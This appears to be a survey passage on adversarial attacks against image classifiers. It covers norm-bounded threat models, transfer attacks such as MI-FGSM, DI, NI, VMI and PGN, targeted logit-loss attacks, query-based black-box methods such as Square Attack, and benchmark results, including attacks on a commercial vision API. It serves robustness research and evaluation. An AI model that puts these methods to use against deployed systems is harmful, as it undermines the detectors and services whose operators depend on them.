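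Real attackers have no reason to respect the epsilon limit. Someone altering a malicious program to evade a detector needs the program to keep working, but the size of the alteration hardly matters. Someone attacking an image classifier may be able to rotate the picture or change a few pixels by a lot. The AutoAttack results of Scionis and colleagues show that robustness inside one ball often fails to carry over to such changes. The CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1.

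| CIFAR-10 model | Norm used in training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal et al. | ℓ∞ | 66.5% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Rade et al. | ℓ2 | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| Jiang et al. | ℓ1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| Maini et al. | all three | 35.5% | 58.9% | 41.3% |

An ℓ1 budget of 12 lets the attacker change twelve of the image's 3,072 values from 0 to 1, or spread the same total over more of them. This reduces the accuracy of the network that ranks first over the whole ℓ∞ curve to 9.1%. A model trained on all three norms has more even results, but its accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is 31 points below that network's.

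Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded attacks are a highly limited model of real threats, but defend using them because the rules are exact. Other people can test and refute a claim such as "60% accuracy at 8/255", but not one as vague as "robust to small changes". An attack paper must then stay within the limits stated for the defence. If a defence is said to be robust to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, ℓ∞ changes of under 0.1 may expose a weakness worth knowing about, but they refute the claim only if they also satisfy the ℓ2 limit. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues consider it meaningless to compare defences built for different norms.

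A second argument is that a model which fails against norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. This holds for attackers who can set pixels exactly, for instance by uploading a file, but is less certain for those who cannot. In the 2016 printing experiments, photographing the printed images undid most of the iterative least-likely attack's successes, so a model could fail badly on digital files and do much better on photographs of them.

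How much the objection matters depends on why someone measures robustness. Carlini and colleagues list three motives: stopping an actual attacker, finding a system's worst-case behaviour, and tracking how far machine vision lags behind human vision. To stop an attacker, an evaluator should start from what the attacker can do, which may be unrelated to 8/255. For comparing machines with humans, a fixed budget works well even if its exact value is arbitrary, because changes of 8 levels hardly affect people but still cause the best networks in the 2026 tests to misclassify about a third of CIFAR-10 images.

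## Black-box attacks after MI-FGSM, 2018 to 2026

An attacker who can reach a model only through a website or an app must either build adversarial images on a surrogate model or learn from the target model's answers. Most researchers who have taken the first approach since 2018 have started from MI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks in 2026 and sorted them into six categories. Their benchmark runs the attacks in four of those categories on top of MI-FGSM by default.

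MI-FGSM suits this role because its loop accepts any direction in place of the plain gradient. With G for that direction, each iteration is

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + G / ‖G‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

MI-FGSM itself uses G = ∇ₓL(xₜ, y). Its best-known successors keep both lines and change only G.

### Four replacements for the gradient

DI-FGSM (diverse inputs, 2019) computes the gradient through a randomly altered copy of the image:

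G = ∇ₓL(R(xₜ), y)

DI-FGSM applies a random transformation R to the image before computing each gradient. With probability p, R resizes the image at random and pads it back to a fixed size; otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. Because the attack draws a new R at every step, successive gradients seldom reinforce a change that works only at exact pixel positions. DI-FGSM needs no more gradient computations than MI-FGSM.

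NI-FGSM (2020) borrows Nesterov's look-ahead from optimisation. It measures the gradient at the point where the momentum is about to carry the image:

G = ∇ₓL(xₜ + α · μ · gₜ, y)

If the next move would overshoot a maximum, the gradient at the look-ahead point points back. As the formula is written, however, the look-ahead is tiny. The absolute values of each normalised gradient add up to 1 across the 268,203 pixel values of a 299 by 299 colour photograph, so after nine steps the look-ahead shifts each pixel value by less than a ten-thousandth of a brightness level on average. Public code often divides by the mean absolute value instead of the sum, which makes the look-ahead large enough to be useful. The same change has no effect on MI-FGSM, which uses only the sign of the accumulated gradient.

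VMI-FGSM (variance tuning, 2021) corrects the gradient using points around the image:

V(x) = (average of ∇L at random points near x) − ∇L(x)

G = ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) + V

In Wang and colleagues' formulation, the attack computes V at the current image, so the two gradients at xₜ cancel and G is the average gradient of the neighbourhood. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that uses the correction V from the previous iteration instead.

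The same paper introduced PGN (penalising gradient norm), which looks for broad maxima of the loss instead of sharp ones. Suppose the surrogate's loss has a sharp peak of height 5 and a broad one of height 4, and the target's loss has the same shape but is shifted by one brightness level. If the sharp peak drops by 4 within one level and the broad one by 0.2, an image on the sharp peak has a loss of only 1 on the target, while an image on the broad peak still has 3.8. PGN therefore subtracts a penalty for steepness and maximises

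L(x′, y) − λ · ‖∇L(x′, y)‖₂

at random points x′ near the current image. The gradient of the penalty involves second derivatives, which are expensive to compute. Ge and colleagues approximate them by comparing two ordinary gradients, one at x′ and one at x*, a short step of size α back down the slope. With δ = λ/α, the new line is

G = average over N points x′ of (1 − δ) · ∇L(x′, y) + δ · ∇L(x*, y)

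They use δ = 0.5 and 20 points within 3ε of the current image. To check the approximation, they added the penalty to I-FGSM without the sampling. On Inception v4, the success rate rose from 27.8% to 39.2% with exact second derivatives and to 37.9% with the approximation. Attacking 1,000 images took 52 seconds without the penalty, 470 seconds with exact second derivatives and 96 seconds with the approximation.

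The next table gives their untargeted success rates for adversarial images generated on Inception v3, with ε = 16/255 and ten iterations. The last column gives the rates against an Inception-ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Inception v4 | ViT | Swin | Defended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 51.0% | 18.9% | 22.2% | 10.9% |
| NI-FGSM | 10 | 61.4% | 20.0% | 25.5% | 11.5% |
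| VMI-FGSM | 210 | 74.8% | 28.4% | 40.8% | 25.0% |
| PGN | 400 | 90.6% | 44.7% | 64.5% | 45.3% |

ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which differ a great deal from the convolutional surrogate, and PGN more than doubled MI-FGSM's success on both.

The penalty probably accounts for only a small part of this. When Ge and colleagues shortened the step to x* until the two gradients nearly coincided, the penalty almost vanished, yet success on Inception v4 fell only from 91.6% to 85.3%. That is still far above MI-FGSM's 51.0%, although they write that PGN degrades to MI-FGSM in this case. In another test, they added the two-gradient formula to MI-FGSM without sampling any neighbours, which raised success only from 50.8% to 56.4%. Most of PGN's advantage therefore seems to come from averaging gradients over a wide neighbourhood. This fits the idea that flat maxima transfer better, since the average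 gradient follows a smoothed version of the loss in which sharp peaks disappear. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory linking flatness to transfer, and later work has produced conflicting results.

The additions also combine well. DI on top of MI-FGSM reached 72.2% on Inception v4, and DI with PGN reached 93.6%.

### What ten iterations hide

All four successors usually run for ten iterations with steps of ε/10, the setting that Dong and colleagues used in 2017. Results labelled "T = 10" are still not directly comparable, because the attacks can compute different numbers of gradients per iteration. PGN computes 400 gradients over its ten iterations, while MI-FGSM computes ten.

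A fixed stopping point suits some pairs of networks and not others. Tao and colleagues found that both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM transferred less well in longer runs. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, found the opposite for MI-FGSM. Running it for five times the usual number of iterations raised its success rate from 88.8% to 93.8% on an ordinary ResNet-50, and from 10.5% to 12.7% on an adversarially trained one.

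Stopping a targeted attack early can reverse the ranking of loss functions. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, compared cross-entropy with Po+Trip, a loss designed to keep the gradient from shrinking. They attacked five networks together and tested on a sixth with a similar architecture. Po+Trip had the higher average success rate after 20 iterations, 56.8% to 51.6%, but cross-entropy was ahead after 100, 87.7% to 84.4%.

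### Targeted transfer over hundreds of iterations

By comparison, Dong and colleagues had reached at most 17.6% on a held-out network, with three times the perturbation budget. Many researchers concluded that targeted transfer required training special networks for each target class. Zhao and colleagues showed that it mainly required a different attack method and more iterations.

The experiments used 1,000 images and their target labels from the 2017 competition's development set, with ε set to 16 pixel levels and a step size of 2. Every attack combined MI-FGSM with DI and TI, which smooths the gradient over neighbouring pixels. The table shows how often another network assigned the target label to adversarial images generated using a single ResNet-50.

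| Network attacked | Loss | 20 iterations | 100 iterations | 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| | Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
| | Logit | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| Inception v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| | Logit | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |

On DenseNet-121, the two losses look about equally good after 20 iterations, when they are 2.4 points apart, but after 300 they are 30 points apart. Running 300 iterations took about three seconds per image on one graphics card, so an attacker has little reason to stop early.

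More iterations improve targeted transfer only when the attack also uses the right techniques. DI alone made targeted transfer work fairly well, whereas momentum or TI alone hardly improved it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that momentum steadies the update direction without making it more accurate for the target class. This also explains why the success rate of targeted MI-FGSM with a logit-based loss never exceeded 6.3% in the 400-iteration tests of 2022.

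The logit loss is as simple as a loss can be. It is the target's logit with a minus sign:

cross-entropy: −log p(t), with derivative p(t) − 1 for the target's logit

logit loss: −z(t), with derivative −1

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target logit shrinks as the surrogate assigns the target more probability. It is −0.5 when the target has half the probability and −0.0001 when it has 99.99%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the stall to this, since the logit loss's derivative stays constant.

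The shrinking gradient cannot be the whole explanation, because the length of MI-FGSM's step does not depend on the gradient's size. Rounding may be part of the answer, since cross-entropy stops raising the target's logit once p(t) rounds to 1. The two losses also push in different directions. Cross-entropy uses part of the perturbation budget to lower the surrogate's runner-up classes, which may not be the runners-up on another network. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues also tried Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, whose derivative, like the logit loss's, does not shrink with confidence. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it did about 20% worse on average than the logit loss, which supports the explanation based on direction. They suspected that suppressing other classes limits how much the target's own logit rises.

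The advantage is largest for hard targets. Zhao and colleagues tested targets of different ranks in the model's prediction for the clean image, down to the least likely of the 1,000 classes, which is the class PGD_LL targets.

| Rank of the target class | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 58.4% | 75.0% |
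| 500th | 43.1% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| 800th | 37.0% | 49.1% | 65.1% |
| 1,000th (least likely) | 25.1% | 38.2% | 52.8% |

With the logit loss, a network that the attacker had never used classified more than half the images as the least-likely class, compared with a quarter for cross-entropy. But cross-entropy was the best of the three losses when the target was the second-ranked class, perhaps because the true class is the main obstacle there and lowering its score helps. The second-ranked class is the easiest target, and testing on it alone would have led to the wrong choice of loss for almost every other target.

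A rival method, TTP, trains a separate generator network for each target class on extra data. With four ResNets as surrogates and DenseNet-121 as the network under attack, the logit attack succeeded on 99.4% of images at ε = 16 and TTP on 92.9%. At ε = 8, the rates fell to 92.6% and 63.2%. With only one surrogate and ε = 16, TTP was a few percentage points ahead.

Zhao and colleagues also sent 100 images to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns up to ten labels per image. Preparing the attack required no queries to the service. The returned labels included the target for 18 images with the logit attack and 7 with cross-entropy. Each attack removed the correct label for 51 images. These figures are from around 2021, and the service has surely changed since.

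Later methods improve the image after the main attack has finished. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) fine-tunes the image and averages the intermediate results. For images built on DenseNet-121 and tested on VGG-16, this raised the targeted success rate of the cross-entropy attack from 11.3% to 50.3%. Weaker attacks gained more. For images built on ResNet-50, the logit attack's success rate rose by about ten points on DenseNet-121 and almost doubled from a very low level on Inception v3.

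### Learning from the target's answers

If the model returns probabilities, an attacker can estimate its gradient without a surrogate. The obvious method is to nudge each pixel value up and down in turn and measure the change in loss. For a 299 by 299 colour photograph, this takes 536,406 queries per gradient.

Ilyas and colleagues made the approach practical in 2018, in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, by changing all the pixels at once in random directions. For m random directions uⱼ and a small distance σ, the estimate is

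ĝ = (1/m) Σⱼ uⱼ · [L(x + σuⱼ, y) − L(x − σuⱼ, y)] / 2σ

Suppose an image has two pixels and the true gradient is (2, −1). Along the direction (1, 1) the loss rises at a rate of 1, and along (1, −1) at a rate of 3. Multiplying each direction by its rate gives (1, 1) and (3, −3), and their average is (2, −1), the true gradient. PGD can then take its step and project as usual.

With 25 directions, one step takes 50 queries and a run of 100 steps takes 5,000. Because 25 directions cover very little of a real image's input space, the estimate has a cosine similarity of only about 0.01 with the true gradient. The attack still increases the loss on average, but slowly, and it shares PGD's problem with masked gradients because it estimates the same gradient.

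Square Attack avoids gradients altogether. It begins with stripes of +ε and −ε across the image, then repeats a simple trial:

1. Pick a random square region of the image.
2. Set the change in that region to +ε or −ε, chosen at random for each colour channel.
3. Query the model, and keep the new image only if the margin between the true class and the strongest wrong class has moved in the attacker's favour.

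Each trial uses one query, and the squares shrink as the attack proceeds. AutoAttack allows 5,000 queries. Plateaus and misleading slopes affect this search less because it jumps between points on the edge of the ball.

Other attacks combine queries with surrogates. BASES attacks a group of surrogates and uses the target's outputs to adjust each surrogate's weight. TREMBA trains a generator on surrogates, then uses queries to search the generator's input space, which has far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels.

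Djilani and colleagues ran these attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images at ε = 4/255 and counted how often the model's prediction changed. On an ordinary ResNet-50, TREMBA succeeded on 89.6% of images and BASES on 81.1%. On a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, TREMBA succeeded on 3.6%, BASES on 2.8%, Square Attack on 16.1%, and SignFlip, which uses only the model's predicted labels, on 4.3%. The paper is unclear about Square Attack's rate on the ordinary network, because it gives 79% in one place as the rate before adversarial training and in another as the rate at ε = 16/255 with twice as many queries.

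In a separate test on the robust network, extra queries helped the hybrid attacks only slightly. Doubling the number of queries raised BASES's success rate from 13.8% to 14.1% and TREMBA's from 32.7% to 37.8%.

### Comparisons under equal settings

Papers introducing a new transfer attack have usually reported that it beats all the others they compare. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, called the existing evaluations unsystematic and sometimes unfair. Their successor paper, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025), groups transfer attacks by the stage of the machine-learning pipeline they alter and compares 23 of them against 11 defences, including Google Cloud Vision.

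Wang and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark covers the most attacks. The table shows untargeted success rates for some of them, with ε = 16/255, ten iterations and a step size of 1.6/255. The surrogate is a ResNet-50, and the averages include the success rate on it.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% | 27.7% |
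| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% | 38.3% |
| NI-FGSM | 66.5% | 38.9% | 15.4% | 29.7% | 40.8% | 40.0% |
| DI-FGSM with momentum | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% | 41.4% | 49.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 53.5% | 41.9% | 52.7% |
| PGN | 88.7% | 85.5% | 50.1% | 73.6% | 49.0% | 70.6% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 47.6% | 77.5% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% | 91.2% |

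MEF also looks for flat maxima, but samples the neighbourhood for its worst points. OPS averages over many transformations and random perturbations of the input.

DI-FGSM comes within about three points of VMI-FGSM on average, although it needs only one gradient per iteration. Several attacks published after VMI-FGSM did worse than it, and AI-FGTM averaged 36.3%, below even plain MI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that many papers compared their methods with weak baselines. They found the same problem with input transformations, some of which had looked strong only because their papers compared them with attacks that change the gradient. But Wang and colleagues gave each attack the same number of iterations, not the same number of gradients, so PGN, MEF and OPS owe part of their lead to more computation.

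Using more surrogates still helps, but less than switching to the best new methods. With four convolutional networks together as surrogates, MI-FGSM fooled ViT on 32.2% of images, more than twice its rate with one. PGN, one of the newer methods, reached 50.1% with a single surrogate.

Success rates against the adversarially trained network are hard to interpret because they count every misclassified image, including those the network would have got wrong without an attack. Even I-FGSM scores 39.7% against this network, five times its rate on ViT, and the weakest attacks in the benchmark all score between 38% and 40%. The network's error rate on clean images is probably close to that. If so, MI-FGSM raises the error rate by a percentage point or two and PGN by about ten, and only OPS has a large effect.

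Targeted attacks almost never transfer to this adversarially trained network. Of nine attacks that transform the input and run for 300 iterations, the best on ordinary networks was L2T, which searches for the most useful transformation at each step. It produced the target label on 93.6% of images for one transformer but on only 0.2% for this network. OPS is listed at 45.2% on this network, far above its 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16, and this result is so unlike those of the other eight attacks that it needs checking.

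### Transfer to robust models

Djilani and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly tested black-box attacks with large budgets against weak targets. LGV trains the surrogate a little further at a high learning rate and attacks the resulting versions in turn. At 4/255, it changed the prediction of an ordinary ResNet-50 on 90.1% of images, but the prediction of an adversarially trained one on only 2.9%.

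They then attacked models from the RobustBench leaderboard, using an ordinary wide ResNet as the surrogate for MI-FGSM. The table lists seven targets from weakest to strongest under AutoAttack.

| Robust target | AutoAttack | Square Attack | MI-FGSM transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 1.28% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 1.68% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 15.1% | 1.34% |
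| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 8.9% | 0.63% |
| Swin-B | 27.1% | 8.7% | 0.37% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 0.56% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 8.6% | 0.49% |

Square Attack ranks the seven models in the same order as AutoAttack but succeeds on roughly a third to two fifths as many images. MI-FGSM separates the first three models from the last four, but its order within each group bears little resemblance to AutoAttack's. It succeeds less often on ResNet-18, the weakest model in the table, than on the next two. These differences are small, since 0.1 points is five images in 5,000.

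The surrogate has the same architecture as the third target, but this gave MI-FGSM no visible advantage. A shared kind of training therefore appears to matter more than a shared architecture.

### The target's weakness or the surrogate's similarity

Djilani and colleagues tested this by changing only the surrogate. With a robust surrogate, the black-box attacks' success rates fell by an average of 35 points against the ordinary ResNet-50 and rose by about six against robust targets. GHOST, which works on random variants of the surrogate, went from a 0.53% success rate against Swin-L to 8.16%. BASES went from 1.26% to 12.55% when a robust model was added to its group of surrogates. A paper that reported only the lower figures would have made Swin-L look about ten times as resistant as one that reported only the higher figures, although the network was the same.

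They also compared the gradients of surrogates and targets on 1,000 images. Robust targets had gradients that aligned better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary surrogates, even when the architectures were very different. When the gradients align, an attack that follows the surrogate's gradient should also raise the target's loss.

Transfer can be a misleading measure of robustness. One model, which mixes the outputs of a robust transformer and an ordinary convolutional network, ranked second on the leaderboard under AutoAttack. Yet MI-FGSM, DI-FGSM, VMI-FGSM and other attacks were more successful against it than against older models with plain adversarial training that ranked far below it. Djilani and colleagues suggest that this is because its ordinary network resembles the surrogates that attackers normally use.

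Similarity between two networks only partly explains transfer, because it is symmetric and cannot account for differences between the two directions. In the 300-iteration tests of *On Success and Simplicity*, the logit attack succeeded on 62.7% of images transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, but on only 11.2% in the other direction. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found a similar imbalance for AlexNet. It was the best network to build images on for eight of the fourteen attacks tested, and for eight it was also the hardest to fool with images built on other networks. The paper concludes that simpler networks are more robust against transferred attacks, but this robustness does not extend to white-box attacks, which have fooled AlexNet since 2013.

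Some surrogates are therefore better than others, and researchers can improve them. DRA, one of the methods in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, retrains the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of natural images in each class. DRA's success rate on the adversarially trained network was 70.8%, compared with 40.6% for MI-FGSM on the ordinary surrogate and 49.0% for PGN, so changing the surrogate helped more on this network than seven years of changes to the gradient step.

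Transfer success also depends on how weak the target is. Even with robust surrogates, the best surrogate-based black-box attack on Swin-L reached 12.55%, about half of what AutoAttack achieves with access to the model's weights. High transfer success is good evidence that a model is weak, since each success is a real adversarial input within the perturbation limit, but low transfer success may only mean that the attacker chose the wrong surrogate.

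Average transfer rates also hide large differences between images. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) estimated how likely an adversarial version of each image was to transfer. For targeted attacks, the mean probability was 0.02 and no image exceeded 0.6. Even for untargeted attacks, very few images reached 0.8. The paper concludes that it is difficult to predict whether a particular image will transfer, so an attacker with only one attempt has much worse odds than one who can send a thousand images and needs a single success.
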